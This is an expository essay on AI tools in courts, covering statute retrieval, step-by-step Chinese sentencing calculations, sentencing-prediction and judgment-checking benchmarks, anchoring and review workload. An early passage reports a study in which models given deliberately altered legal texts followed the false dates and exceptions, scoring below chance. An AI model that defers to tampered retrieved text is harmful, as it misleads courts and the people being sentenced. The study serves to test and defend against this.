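The typical danger under a code is that an incomplete answer looks complete. A system can display the correct wording of an article without showing that a court decision supplies a number the article leaves out, or changed that number last year. A simple remedy is to attach to each article the dated decisions that define its terms, and have an editor update the list whenever a supreme court changes its reading. The main danger under precedent is that a judgment can be genuine, relevant and accurately quoted but no longer good law. A list of provisions in force cannot reveal this, so someone has to trace how later courts treated the judgment.

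In both systems, a model may rely on whatever text the database returns, even when that text is wrong. Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, wrote 1,127 multiple-choice questions about European Union acts that repeal, correct or extend one another. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 71% correctly from memory and 98% with the texts of the acts. When the researchers altered the texts, for example by changing a date or an exception, it scored 14%, well below the 25% expected from guessing. GPT-OSS 120B scored 63%, 93% and 13% under the same three conditions. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, scored 32% with the altered texts.

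The altered texts may make the models look worse than they are, because a court wants software to follow the law it retrieves, even when that law contradicts what the model learned in training. The prompt allowed the models to disregard misleading material, but an official-looking regulation with a changed date shows little sign of being misleading. Courts therefore have to protect the database by limiting who can edit it and regularly comparing it with the official publications.

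## Recommending a sentence

Even a carefully guarded database of statutes does not settle most sentences. For the theft of a locked bicycle, German law allows any term from three months to ten years, which is 118 possible sentences in whole months. The legislature sets the range for the offence, and the judge must choose a sentence within it for the particular offender. Section 46 of the German Criminal Code makes the offender's guilt the basis of the sentence and lists factors to weigh, such as motive, consequences, previous life and behaviour after the offence, but gives them no numerical weights.

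Other countries add official guidelines. In Korea, the Sentencing Commission's *절도범죄 양형기준* (2022) gives three ranges for ordinary theft: 4 to 10 months in mitigated cases, 6 to 18 months in basic ones and 10 months to 2 years in aggravated ones. The statutory maximum is six years. Korean judges may depart from the guideline if they explain why. According to the document, parliament has since amended some of the articles covered, so parts of the guideline may no longer apply. Sentencing software therefore has to record the dates of its guidelines as well as its statutes.

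### Five steps in a Chinese theft case

China's method seems the easiest to automate. In 2021 the Supreme People's Court and the national prosecution service issued guiding opinions on sentencing for 23 types of crime, according to Xinhua's *China tightens use of lenient sentencing for severe crimes* (2021). Each province then adds its own detailed rules.

Suppose a man steals four racing bicycles worth 80,000 yuan from a shop, in a province where a "large" amount begins at 50,000. Two years ago he finished a prison sentence for theft. He confesses when the police question him and returns all four bicycles.

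1. **Statutory range.** The amount is "large", so Article 264 sets a range of three to ten years.
2. **Starting point.** For a theft that just reaches the "large" threshold, the 2021 guidelines put the starting point between three and four years. The judge picks 36 months.
3. **Base sentence.** The judge adds time for whatever goes beyond the threshold. If the provincial rules add a month for every 5,000 yuan, the extra 30,000 adds six months, and the base sentence is 42 months.
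4. **Percentage adjustments.** A repeat offender's sentence rises by 10% to 40%. A confession can lower it by up to 20%, and returning the property by up to 30%. The judge chooses +20%, −10% and −20%, which add up to −10%. The result is 42 × 0.9 = 37.8 months.
5. **Final sentence.** The judge checks that the result lies within the statutory range and suits the case as a whole, and may move it by up to 20%. Here the judge rounds it to 38 months.

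Provincial rules can be very detailed at the third step. 郑州晚报 (2014) reported that rules in Henan, now of historical interest, added three to six months for each additional person lightly injured in an assault and one to two years for each additional person seriously injured.

The judge chose most of the numbers in this calculation. Under the national guidelines alone, a very lenient judge could start at 36 months and apply the largest reductions and the smallest increase, giving 25 months, which the statutory minimum raises to 36. A very harsh judge could start at 48, add 40% for the earlier conviction, give no credit for the confession or the returned bicycles, and then use the 20% margin to reach almost 91 months. Provincial rules and appeals narrow the gap, but two programs could follow the national method on the same facts and recommend sentences more than four years apart.

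彭雅丽's *量刑指导意见的司法实践与重构* studies how courts apply the sentencing guidelines to theft and finds that mitigating factors had less effect on prison terms than aggravating ones. The paper proposes replacing the range of starting points for each offence with a single one, and having the judge settle everything that bears on guilt before considering the risk of further crime.

### What one missed fact does

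Suppose the software overlooks the earlier prison sentence. The adjustments now add up to −30%, which gives 29.4 months. Neither the confession nor the returned bicycles allows a court to go below the statutory minimum, so the recommendation is 36 months. That is only two months less than 38, but Chinese courts can suspend sentences of up to three years, except for repeat offenders. Because of the software's error, a court could suspend the sentence of a man who should be in prison.

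Now suppose the software finds the conviction but misses that the man surrendered to the police before they suspected him. Surrender can lower the sentence by up to 40%. If the judge would have allowed 30% for it instead of the 10% for the confession, the adjustments again add up to −30%, and the result is again 29.4 months. But surrender allows a court to go below the minimum, so the proper sentence is about 29 months and the software's recommendation is nine months too long. A program that only adds percentages cannot distinguish this case from the previous one.

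Other mistakes come from misapplying the rules for combining factors. Most percentages are added together, but a few, including those for attempts and for accomplices with a minor role, are applied first, and the rest are applied to the reduced sentence. For example, a 30% reduction for a minor role and another 10% reduction turn 42 months into 26.5, whereas adding the percentages would give 25.2. A guilty plea under China's leniency procedure can also reduce the sentence, but the guidelines don't allow this reduction to be added to those for confessing or returning property.

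黎宏, in *论盗窃罪数额犯的未遂*, discusses thieves who try to steal a "large" or "especially large" sum but get away with much less, and argues that the court should punish whichever offence is graver, the attempt or the completed theft. When the attempt is graver, a program that uses only the value stolen would start from the wrong sentencing range.

### Three ways to compute a term

With the simplest software, the user enters the offence and its circumstances, and the program shows the sentences from matching past cases. Anyone can read those cases and argue that they differ from the present one. But matches become scarce as the user enters more circumstances. Ten yes-or-no circumstances have 1,024 possible combinations, so a collection of 10,000 theft judgments contains, on average, fewer than ten cases per combination.

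Direct prediction avoids this by training a program on all the cases at once. The program reads the facts and outputs a term, as the CAIL2018 classifiers do and as a large language model does when someone asks it for a number. It always gives an answer, even for a combination of facts that no court has seen, but the user gets no calculation to check.

Software can also imitate the official method by looking up the article, the provincial threshold and the guideline, listing the factors, and calculating the sentence. A judge who sees "repeat offender, +20%" can correct that line if the earlier sentence ended six years ago, because the rule covers only five years. But the choice of 20% rather than 35% still comes from patterns in past judgments.

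*Multi-Source Retrieval and Reasoning for Legal Sentencing Prediction* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a system of this kind, MSR². One of its cases shows why such a system needs more than the statute. In Hunan province in 2021, a man named Deng took 50,000 yuan from a buyer for timber he did not own. He confessed, repaid the money and obtained the victim's forgiveness. The fraud article, like the theft article, sets three to ten years for a "large" amount without giving a figure. The provincial rules count 50,000 yuan as large, and the court sentenced Deng to three years. MSR² found the provincial rule and predicted three years. An older system that relied on statutes and past cases did not find it and predicted one to two years.

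The case tests little more than whether a program finds the threshold. The reductions for the confession and the repayment total 40%, so any base sentence up to five years would have ended at the three-year minimum.

MSR² is built on Qwen3-8B, a small model that anyone can download. While it reasons, it can search 51,784 statutory texts, about 1,200 law books, 10.7 million criminal judgments and 200 provincial and municipal sentencing guidelines. Each search returns three results. Chen and colleagues trained it by reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more likely. Four fifths of the reward depended on whether the sentence fell in the right band, and one fifth on the list of sentencing factors, which a larger model graded. They included the second part because a model can reach the right term for the wrong reasons.

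They trained and tested the system on 82,138 cases from CAIL2018, holding out a tenth for testing, and also tested it on 1,698 newer cases. They excluded defendants who had several charges or were sentenced to life or death. The case facts came from finished judgments. The table shows the percentage of cases in which each system chose the correct one of ten prison-term bands.

| System | Legal texts supplied | Newer cases | CAIL2018 |
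|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier that counts words | None | 33.2 | 42.1 |
| BERT, a small language classifier | None | 33.6 | 42.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning step by step | None | 22.7 | 20.6 |
| Qwen3-8B with the same searches, no training | Yes | 29.0 | 28.2 |
| Qwen3-8B trained on past cases | None | 37.6 | 41.8 |
| Qwen3-235B, answering directly | None | 37.3 | 38.1 |
| MSR² | Yes | 44.3 | 46.2 |

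MSR² performed best but was still wrong more than half the time. On CAIL2018, it beat a word-counting program by four points. Its 11-point lead on the newer cases is more impressive, because the classifiers had learned patterns specific to the older data.

The extra legal sources explain only part of the gain. In the last training stage at which Chen and colleagues compared versions, the full system scored 38.4% on the newer cases, and a version that could search only statutes scored 35.1%. Missing thresholds are evidently a smaller obstacle than the choices the rules leave to judges.

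The comparison with the older system is also open to doubt. Chen and colleagues ran the older system with GPT-4o-mini and got about 28% on both sets, but Wu and colleagues, who built it, had reported more than 40% on both with a different language model. Against those figures, MSR² is slightly behind on CAIL2018 and level on the newer cases, though the two teams' samples may differ. Neither team tested anything close to the strongest models of late 2026, which would do better at finding thresholds and adding percentages, but we don't know how much better they would be at guessing a judge's choices.

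### Three months too many

Suppose a program proposes nine months when the right sentence is six, and 123 months when the right sentence is 120. Both errors are three months, but the first makes the sentence 50% longer and the second only 2.5%. If the first defendant has already spent five months in custody, which counts towards the sentence, the time left to serve rises from one month to four.

These errors score very differently under common measures. Both count as correct if the test accepts any answer within three months. The scoring in the CAIL2018 competition would deduct a fifth of the mark for the first and nothing for the second. Sorting sentences into ten bands also produces odd results, because the shortest band ends at six months and the longest has no upper limit. A prediction of seven months for a six-month sentence counts as wrong, while a prediction of fifteen years for a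 sentence of ten years and one month counts as correct.

A difference of three months can also matter most in the middle of the scale, where it can determine whether a sentence may be suspended. A Chinese court can suspend a sentence of 36 months but not one of 39, and in Germany the limit is two years. A program with a small average error may still put many people on the wrong side of the limit, so a court should ask for the error rate near it.

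In the Taiwanese test by Chen, Yeh and colleagues, where the models had no statute text, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.907 out of 1 on a logarithmic measure of prison terms. If the measure follows the usual formula, which divides the gap between the logarithms of the predicted and actual terms by the logarithm of 216 months, that score corresponds to being off by a factor of about 1.65. For an actual sentence of 12 months, that means predicting roughly 7 or 20 months. GPT-5.2 scored 0.876, which corresponds to a factor of nearly two.

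Llama-Taiwan-8B, a small Taiwanese model, had the best score for terms within three months, at 57%, although it had come close to last on the exam questions. Chen, Yeh and colleagues infer that it had memorised judgments.

### What courts in Taiwan, China and Korea use

Taiwan's Judicial Yuan chose the counting method and has run public sentencing information systems since 2011, beginning with sexual offences. A user selects the offence and the circumstances and sees the number of matching past judgments, with the range and average of their sentences. A version from early 2023 uses AI to label the circumstances in the judgments. The judge, the prosecutor and the defence can all consult the same figures, which makes the system easier to defend than the drafting tool that the Judicial Yuan suspended. Asking a chatbot instead would be unwise, because nearly all the models in the Taiwanese test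 misjudged the country's criminal penalties.

Under China's leniency procedure for guilty pleas, written into law in 2018, the prosecutor proposes a sentence that the defendant accepts, and the court should generally adopt it. The software Xiao Baogong helps prosecutors and judges calculate a prison term from the facts of a case. Its figure may therefore reach a judge as the prosecutor's proposal, which need not disclose that software calculated it.

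Other Chinese software compares a planned sentence with those in similar cases and warns the judge, or the judge's superiors, if it deviates too far. 吴雨豪 (2021), in *量刑自由裁量权的边界*, would compare judges instead of single sentences. Courts would leave alone the judges who stay near the collective average and examine those who consistently depart from it, especially if they do so for more than one offence. This is a better use of statistics, because one unusual sentence may have a good reason, while fifty from the same judge probably have a common cause. However, the proposal would add to the pressure to conform that Shanghai's alerts already create.

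So far, Korea has mainly made plans for AI in sentencing. In August 2025, an advisory panel recommended that the courts gradually introduce AI support for sentencing, provided that tests show it to be fair and reliable and judges keep the final review, according to MLex's *AI may be used to support trial sentencing, South Korea panel advises* (2025). In December 2025, the Supreme Court adopted a Judicial AI Roadmap whose tasks include improving the sentencing system and assessing the risk of reoffending. 최 (2026), in *법원 AI 예산 108억원 편성하고도 집행 0원*, reports that the Sentencing Commission had a 2026 budget of 6.578 billion won for sentencing AI, but by September had spent none of it and had not chosen a contractor.

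The courts' general AI platform is further along. It draws on every ruling since 2013, and in later phases it is expected to summarise case files and check draft rulings for logical errors, according to The Korea Times' *AI expected to streamline dockets, reduce backlogs in Korean courts*.

Common-law countries have sentencing guidelines too, so the code makes less difference here than elsewhere. The Sentencing Council's *Theft*, the guideline for England and Wales, sorts cases by harm and culpability. A theft in the top category of both has a starting point of three and a half years and a range of two and a half to six years. As in China, the court then adjusts for matters such as earlier convictions and a guilty plea. The United States also has federal guidelines, the latest amendments to which took effect on 1 November 2026, according to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Adopted Amendments*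 (2026). American practice differs in its use of risk scores, which estimate whether a person will offend again. Even a perfectly accurate score would not measure how serious the offence was. The best-known tool, COMPAS, rates people from 1 to 10 using 137 factors. A Wisconsin court gave Eric Loomis six years after seeing his score, and the state's supreme court rejected his appeal. The Asia Business Daily's *AI Algorithms with Opaque Decision Processes May Be Difficult to Subject to Judicial Control* recounts the case and the 2016 finding by the news organisation ProPublica that COMPAS predicted higher risks for Black people than for white people. Ferrari and colleagues count this early experience among the reasons American courts are cautious.

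### Do the tools make sentences more alike?

吴雨豪 examined nearly 50,000 judgments from Beijing on theft, fraud, robbery, intentional injury and traffic offences. Differences between judges explained 5% to 11% of the variation in sentences. Most judges stayed close to the average, but a few departed from it markedly, some of them for several offences.

If a tool removed every difference between judges in those courts, at least 89% of the variation in sentences would remain. Much of that variation is legitimate because the cases differ. Some may come from individual judges sentencing inconsistently from one day to the next, which the Beijing figures don't measure. For a defendant who gets one of the few outlying judges, though, the difference may be years.

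There is little evidence that the software itself has narrowed any gap. Shenzhen's fall in appeals and reversals covers all kinds of cases and coincided with other reforms, and the Korean system does not exist yet. The best measurement comes from Virginia, where the economists Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that judges responded to risk scores but often departed from the accompanying advice, and neither imprisonment nor reoffending fell detectably.

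A court could test the tool by giving its recommendation to judges in a random half of theft cases, withholding it in the other half, and comparing the spread of sentences and the rate of successful appeals. A narrower spread would not be enough to show that the tool improves sentencing, since a tool that proposed 12 months for everyone would also narrow the spread.

### What this offender deserves

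The usual legal objection to sentencing software rests on the culpability principle, under which the punishment must match the guilt of the individual offender. An average of past sentences reflects the guilt of other offenders. If half of past thieves got 6 months because they were first offenders and half got 18 because they were not, the average is 12 months, which is too long for the first group and too short for the second.

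白建军 (2010), in *裸刑均值的意义*, argues instead that the benchmark should be the average of the sentences courts have actually imposed. The paper uses more than 70,000 cases from 77 Chinese courts to show that real sentences lie well below the middle of the statutory range. A judge or program that treated the middle of a three-to-ten-year range as normal would start at six and a half years and punish most people too harshly. The average therefore shows where ordinary cases fall, which the code does not, but the judge still has to decide how far a particular case is from ordinary.

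Choi and Oh (2026), in *Governing adjudication with AI*, review Korean research on predicting judgments and conclude that the legal and technical research has developed separately. They found no study that an engineer and a jurist wrote together, and no legal study that evaluated a Korean model. They want developers to build the culpability principle, the duty to give reasons and judicial independence into the design, instead of adding safeguards afterwards. They recommend that the courts start by regulating access to data and testing simple programs whose results they can break down by factor.

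Such a breakdown might show that an earlier conviction added four months to a prediction. This describes how the program behaves but does not justify the four months. The breakdown may be most useful when it reveals an increase that is hard to defend, such as six weeks added because the defendant was unemployed.

Choi and Oh also want separate predictions for guilt, the applicable article and the sentence, which would keep a sentencing program from assuming guilt.

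### Old bias and new anchors

Past sentences reflect factors that the law does not recognise. 胡昌明, 马铁丰 and 赵荀 (2023), in *量刑确定性的实证研究*, found that Chinese judges' theft sentences broadly follow the legal factors, but that the defendant's status and the judge's own career also have a significant effect. A program trained on those sentences will learn the effect of the defendant's status. Deleting the status from the data may not prevent this, because the program can often infer it from an address or an occupation.

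The same statistics can also reveal a bias that nobody would notice in a single courtroom. Software that follows the official steps has no field for "migrant worker", but bias can still enter through the choice between a 10% and a 20% reduction for a confession. Developers can test for this bias by changing only the defendant's status and rerunning the case.

Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen. In *Playing Dice With Criminal Sentences* (2006), the psychologists Birte Englich, Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack gave German legal professionals a shoplifting case and had them roll dice, loaded by the researchers, to set the prosecutor's demand. Those who rolled a 9 proposed about eight months on average, and those who rolled a 3 proposed about five. The participants knew the number came from dice, so a number from an official system based on millions of judgments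 is likely to have a stronger effect. Sivri's thesis on AI and judicial reasoning treats such a system's outputs as "nudges" that interact with judges' mental shortcuts.

Supporters can reply that judges are already anchored by the prosecutor's demand, and that a figure based on thousands of cases is a better anchor. That is a fair point, since a recommendation is meant to pull judges towards a sound number. But it does harm when the number is wrong for a particular offender and the judge has stopped looking for reasons to depart from it. The law professor Lee Ho-sun told The Korea Times that judges may check the output at first but come to depend on it over time.

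Having judges decide before they ask for a draft, as in Shenzhen, can reduce the problem. If judges also have to record a provisional sentence before the software shows its own, the court can track how often they change it and in which direction. This saves the judge no time, which is probably why a busy court would be tempted to reverse the order. Showing a range and the most similar cases instead of a single figure also helps, but judges may treat the middle of the range as the answer.

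When judges follow the software's recommendations, the resulting sentences become part of its data. Suppose sentences for one kind of theft average 10 months, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 4 months. The software recommends 10 months and warns about any sentence more than two standard deviations away, meaning above 18 months or below 2. Judges adopt the recommendation in a random half of cases and otherwise decide as before. In the next year's data, the standard deviation is 4 × √0.5, or about 2.8 months, and the upper threshold for a warning falls to just below 16 months. A judge who gives 17 months now gets a warning that the same sentence would not have triggered a year earlier, although neither the law nor the judges' opinions have changed.

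The apparent agreement would also strengthen the case for the recommendation, since half of the new evidence for 10 months is the software's own advice. A court can prevent this by recording whether the judge saw a recommendation in each case and calculating the averages and warning limits only from cases in which the judge did not. The court would need new cases of this kind every year, chosen at random, so it would have to keep withholding the tool from some judges even if it works well.

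## Drafting the reasons and checking them before signature

A judge who has settled the sentence still has to justify it in writing. In Germany, section 267 of the Code of Criminal Procedure requires the reasons for a conviction to state the proven facts that meet the elements of the offence, the article the court applied, and the considerations that decided the sentence. If the court inferred a fact from other facts, the judgment should give those facts as well. Judges nearly always have to infer a thief's intention, so a judgment against the man with the bicycle should mention the bolt cutters and the cellar.

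The reasons also have to answer the parties' main arguments. Suppose the man's lawyer relies on the neighbour's statement that he would return the bicycle by evening, and the judgment never mentions the neighbour. The man cannot tell whether the judge disbelieved the statement or overlooked it. An appeal court that reviews only points of law cannot tell either, because it works from the written judgment and does not hear the neighbour again.

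Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) note in *AppealCase* that appeal courts in civil-law countries often reassess the facts as well as the law, while those in common-law countries usually accept the trial court's findings and look for legal errors. Where precedent is binding, a careless sentence that a higher court leaves in a machine-drafted judgment could also decide later cases between other parties.

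### Before or after the decision

If software drafts the reasons before the judge has decided, the draft also proposes a result, whereas a later draft only justifies the result the judge has chosen. Courts that describe their practice tend to say that the judge decides first, as in Shenzhen. At the Rotterdam District Court, according to the Dutch legal news site Advocatie, AI helped to structure and word the reasons for a sentence, and the judges and a court lawyer checked and corrected its suggestions. The American federal judge Xavier Rodriguez sometimes has AI draft a ruling after he has decided, in areas of law that he knows well, according to Minnesota Lawyer (2026), but few of his colleagues do. In LawSites' *Survey finds majority of federal judges have used AI in their work* (2026), 30% of judges had used it for legal research and only 1.8% for drafting documents that go on the court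 file.

Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, tested the effect of the order of work with 150 laypeople in Spain. Each participant read three short criminal cases, each with seven witness statements that all pointed towards guilt or all towards innocence, and rated the probability of guilt as high, medium or low. A supposed AI system also gave a rating, which was right in the first two cases and wrong in the third. About half gave their own rating before seeing the system's, and the others gave theirs afterwards.

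When the system was wrong, 66% of those who rated before seeing its answer were right, compared with 37% of those who saw its answer first. When the system was right, 63% of those who saw its answer first got both cases right, compared with 35% of those who rated before seeing it.

The benefit of rating first did not last. Those participants then saw the system's wrong rating and could confirm or change it, and only 43% gave the right answer. At least 17 of the 49 who had been right must have changed their minds. Laypeople rating invented cases may do so more easily than judges, but a court that wants an independent decision should not show the judge a competing answer right after the judge decides.

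When a judge decides a case and then has a model draft the reasons, the draft always supports the judge's first view with selected information and well-built arguments. Liu Zhuang calls this the "echo of bias" in an interview with 第一财经. The judge may miss mistakes they would have found by thinking the case through and writing alone. On this theory, the danger grows as models write better.

Suppose the judge in the bicycle case provisionally decides to convict. Without a model, the judge has to explain in writing why the neighbour's statement does not matter, and may find no good explanation. A model supplies an explanation in seconds, perhaps that the man mentioned returning the bicycle only to avoid suspicion. The judge reads it, finds it plausible and signs the reasons.

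In *Law is vulnerable to AI influence; interface design can help*, Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman ask whether a judge who does not draft the opinion is deciding the case, since lawyers have traditionally thought that much of a judge's analysis happens in the writing. They quote Liu and Li's warning that judges can easily overlook errors that "align with their decisions". But Liu told 第一财经 that there is not yet enough evidence for the theory and that it is mainly a researcher's worry. A court could test it by having judges make a provisional decision, then asking some to write their own reasons and giving others a draft, and comparing how often judges in each group change their minds.

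A court can also have the model draft the opposite ruling. If the draft for unauthorised use explains the evidence about the cellar better than the draft for theft explains the evidence about the neighbour, the judge has reason to reconsider. The judge has to read a second draft, so this makes sense only where the parties dispute an element that decides the case.

### Does the duty to give reasons limit delegation?

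The Brazilian lawyer Northon Salomão De Oliveira argues that giving reasons is part of what makes a decision judicial, and that transparency is only one of its purposes, according to Legal Theory Blog's *De Oliveira on the AI Judge and the Future of Judicial Power* (2026). In his view, a court may bind the parties only if a human judge has written, and can defend, a justification for their particular case that others can review. Statistical systems cannot provide one, however accurate they are on average, because their outputs rest on correlations. Software may therefore support a decision but not replace it, and his test is whether human-written reasoning is still the operative legal act.

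The argument works well against a program that proposes nine months because similar thieves got nine months. The figure doesn't explain why this thief deserves that sentence. The argument is weaker against a model that drafts reasons, because the draft can include a citation of the article, a discussion of the bolt cutters and a reply to the neighbour.

The strongest reply is that the losing party contests the written reasons, and if these are complete, the appeal court can review them equally well whether a judge, a clerk or a machine wrote them. Judges in many countries already sign reasons that their clerks drafted. Human reasons also leave out some of what influenced the decision, as the American experiment on the war crimes appeal suggested, so a rule that reasons must reveal the true cause of a decision would invalidate many human judgments too.

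However, a judge can ask a clerk why a sentence is in the draft, and the clerk can admit to having had doubts. A model's answer to the same question is newly generated text, which may have little to do with how the sentence came about. The reply therefore doesn't refute De Oliveira's demand that the judge be able to defend the reasons, which a judge can do only after checking the draft. The demand that the judge also write them seems too strict.

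### What the models get wrong

*ChJGBench* tests how well models draft reasons and rulings from a court's findings. It contains 3,462 Chinese judgments from 2019 to 2024. The nine models received each judgment's opening, background and findings, along with a few worked examples, but not the text of the law. Another model, Qwen3-Plus, extracted the main points from each draft, and a program compared them with the real judgment. The table shows the best score any model reached on each point. Administrative cases are disputes with a public authority.

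| Point compared | Criminal | Civil | Administrative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles cited | 0.746 | 0.595 | 0.578 |
| Issues in dispute | 0.824 | 0.826 | 0.807 |
| Steps in the reasoning | 0.758 | 0.722 | 0.735 |
| Charge, or how far the claims succeeded | 0.977 | 0.828 | 0.852 |
| Fine, or sum to pay | 0.611 | 0.758 | 0.441 |

Gemini 3 Pro Preview cited the articles best in all three kinds of case and had the highest averages, at 0.801 in criminal cases, 0.730 in civil and 0.677 in administrative. *ChJGBench* suggests that models do better on criminal cases because those judgments follow a more uniform pattern. The benchmark oversampled rare kinds of dispute, so scores on a court's ordinary caseload might be higher.

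Some models reasoned well but often cited the wrong articles. In civil cases, DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.698 for its reasoning steps but 0.232 for the articles it cited. A judge would find the right issues and sensible arguments in such a draft, but mostly the wrong law. The scoring method may explain part of the gap, because a model gets no credit for citing China's Civil Code where the court applied the old Contract Law. Retrieval should also help, as it did with the Thai court decisions.

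The scores for money amounts are more lenient than they appear. Each score is 1 minus a fraction, which is the difference between the court's sum and the draft's sum divided by the larger of the two. If the court ordered 80,000 yuan and the draft orders 100,000, the score is 1 − 20,000 ÷ 100,000 = 0.8, although the debtor would pay 20,000 yuan too much.

In criminal cases, the best score for recognising repeat offenders was only 0.753, which matters because a Chinese court may not suspend a repeat offender's sentence. LegalOne, a small model trained on legal texts, averaged 0.776 in criminal cases, matching the large general models, but only 0.657 in civil cases and 0.572 in administrative ones. A court that wants to run a small model on its own computers might therefore start with criminal drafts, though mistakes there can deprive people of their liberty.

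### Machines that look for errors

If models make such mistakes, other models may be able to find them. *AR-BENCH* (January 2026) tests this on 8,700 Chinese criminal judgments, some of them altered by hand to contain an error. The errors were a wrong charge, a missing charge, a sentence outside the legal range, a sentence that ignored the sentencing factors, and two kinds of unlawful fine. Fourteen models had to decide whether each judgment contained an error, name its type and correct it. They were given the facts and the judgment but not the text of the law. The table shows the percentage of right answers for five of the models.

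| Model | Noticed whether there was an error | Named the type | Corrected it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 92.3 | 93.9 | 72.6 |
| Qwen3-Max | 92.0 | 94.8 | 74.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 87.5 | 91.8 | 72.6 |
| GPT-5.1 | 86.4 | 89.4 | 50.9 |
| Farui-Plus, a legal model | 48.1 | 66.4 | 52.7 |

The models were much better at detecting errors than at correcting them, so for now a court should use such a checker only to flag errors and leave the corrections to the judge.

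*AR-BENCH* also tested Qwen3-Max with different inputs. Given only the facts and the altered ruling, the model assessed 91.8% of judgments correctly. Adding the flawed reasons raised this to 94.6%, which suggests that written reasons make a mistake easier to find even when they are wrong. Adding the text of the articles cited in the flawed judgment lowered it to 92.8%. *AR-BENCH* suggests that long statutory texts may distract the model. The differences are small, but they are a reason not to paste every cited article into the prompt. A checker might do better with one article and one question at a time.

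People also reviewed 150 of the judgments. Their macro F1 for detecting errors was 49.5, and Qwen3-Max's was 48.5. These scores are probably low because all 150 judgments contained errors. Macro F1 would then average the score for "error" with a zero for "no error", so nobody could score above 50. In that case, people found about 98% of the errors and the model about 94%, and the comparison did not measure false alarms. People were clearly better at correcting errors, scoring 70.1 against the model's 53.8.

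Real errors in judgments are harder for models to find than planted ones. Huang and colleagues' *AppealCase* pairs the first judgment with the appeal judgment in 10,000 Chinese civil cases, chosen so that the appeal court had changed the result in half of them. Twenty models were given the first judgment and the appeal claims, but not the text of the law, and had to predict whether the appeal court would find an error of fact or of law. Doubao-1.5-pro had the best macro F1, 44.6, and GPT-4.1 scored 32.6. A small Qwen3 model scored 56.1 after training on such cases.

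All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones would probably do better, but part of the difficulty would remain. In 4,519 of the 10,000 cases, new information, usually new evidence, emerged on appeal. The best model, Qwen2.5-72B, reached 57.4 when given that information, but no check before signature could have used the information. Two courts can also read an open-ended term differently without either making a mistake. And a program that reads only the judgment has little chance of noticing what the judge left out, so it needs the case file as well.

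### Six checks before signing

A checker is most reliable when it compares the draft with something definite, such as a statute or a page of the file. The quickest comparisons should come first, because a draft that cites an invented article needs correction whatever the other checks find.

1. Does every cited article exist? Software can look up each number without help, and the judge need not see a draft that fails.
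2. Is it the right version? Software can compare the quoted wording with a dated database and list any amendments. The judge confirms which event fixes the date and, in a criminal case, which version is milder.
3. Does the article support the statement that cites it? Software can show the text beside the draft's description, and a second model can mark likely mismatches. The judge should read the article, along with any judicial interpretation or court ruling that supplies a number the article lacks.
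4. Does the file support every element? Software can link each element to a page and flag any quotation that does not appear in the file. The judge decides whether the evidence is credible and whether it proves the element.
5. Does the result follow? Software can redo the sums, check the statutory range and compare the reasons with the ruling, in case one gives eight months and the other eighteen. It can also change one fact and see whether the result changes, as in metamorphic testing. The judge looks for exceptions and decides whether an open-ended term covers the facts.
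6. Does the draft answer every claim and every main argument? Software can list the points in the parties' submissions and match them to passages in the draft. The judge decides whether each passage is a real answer.

Suppose a draft convicts the man of theft under section 242, quotes the current wording exactly and adds, "The defendant admitted that he wanted to keep the bicycle." The draft passes the checks on the article. It fails the check against the file, because the man said in his statement only that he fell asleep. It also fails the check on arguments if it doesn't mention the neighbour.

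The judge should work from the original documents when checking the file and the arguments. If the same model summarised the file and wrote the draft, it may have left the neighbour out of both, and comparing the two texts would not reveal the omission.

Where precedent is the main authority, the judge also has to check that every cited case is still good law. This slows the early checks, and a lawyer has to do more of them.

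### The arithmetic of review

Suppose, for illustration, that software writes 100,000 drafts in a year and 5,000 of them (5%) contain an error that would make the judgment wrong. If judges catch 80% of those 5,000, they correct 4,000 and sign 1,000 wrong judgments.

A better model does not necessarily reduce the number of faulty drafts that judges miss. Suppose the error rate halves to 2.5%, but judges come to trust the drafts and catch only 60% of the errors. Of 100,000 drafts, 2,500 would be faulty and judges would miss 1,000 of them, the same number as before.

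A software check can help if it makes different mistakes from the judges. If it catches 80% of the 1,000 errors that the judges missed, 200 remain. Far more remain if it tends to fail on the same drafts as the judges, perhaps because the same persuasive passage misleads both. The check will also raise false alarms: if it flags 80% of the 5,000 faulty drafts and 10% of the 95,000 sound ones, it issues 4,000 correct warnings and 9,500 mistaken ones. Only about three in ten warnings are then correct, and judges may stop reading them.

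Thorough review takes time. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026), trained law students checked Los Angeles debt cases against a fixed list of requirements. The average file had about 55 pages, and a check took 14.1 minutes. Zheng reports that the average Shenzhen judge had 744 cases in 2025. At the students' pace, checking drafts for all of them would take about 175 hours, or more than four working weeks, and many would be harder than a debt case.

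The 1,000 wrong judgments should be compared with the number of wrong judgments that courts already sign without software. In the Los Angeles cases, creditors sought default judgments after defendants did not respond. Court staff have about four minutes for each case. Worledge and colleagues audited 188 cases that the creditor had won. In 4%, the court should have refused judgment, for example because the creditor sued too late. In 10%, it should have awarded less, and in 32%, the creditor should have corrected the papers before judgment.

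### What helps reviewers catch mistakes

Worledge and colleagues then ran an experiment on these debt cases. California has a common-law system, but its Civil Code lists what a debt buyer must prove, so the work resembles checking the elements of an article. After 80 minutes of training, 66 law students each reviewed 12 files, with at most ten minutes per file. Half worked alone, and the others had an assistant built on GPT-4.1 that assessed whether each requirement was satisfied and gave its reasons.

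The assistant first extracted quotations from the file and searched for them in the original documents. It discarded any it could not find, and only then wrote its answer. Each student could click through to the highlighted passage.

Averaged across the requirements, students using the assistant were correct about 5.3 percentage points more often than those working alone, and they took about a quarter less time. They noticed 17 of the 18 cases in which the creditor had asked for too much, while the students working alone noticed 11. They caught most of the assistant's mistakes but accepted some wrong recommendations on points that the unaided students had judged correctly. On most requirements they did only slightly better than the assistant alone, and on one they did worse. Experienced court staff with four minutes per case might behave differently.

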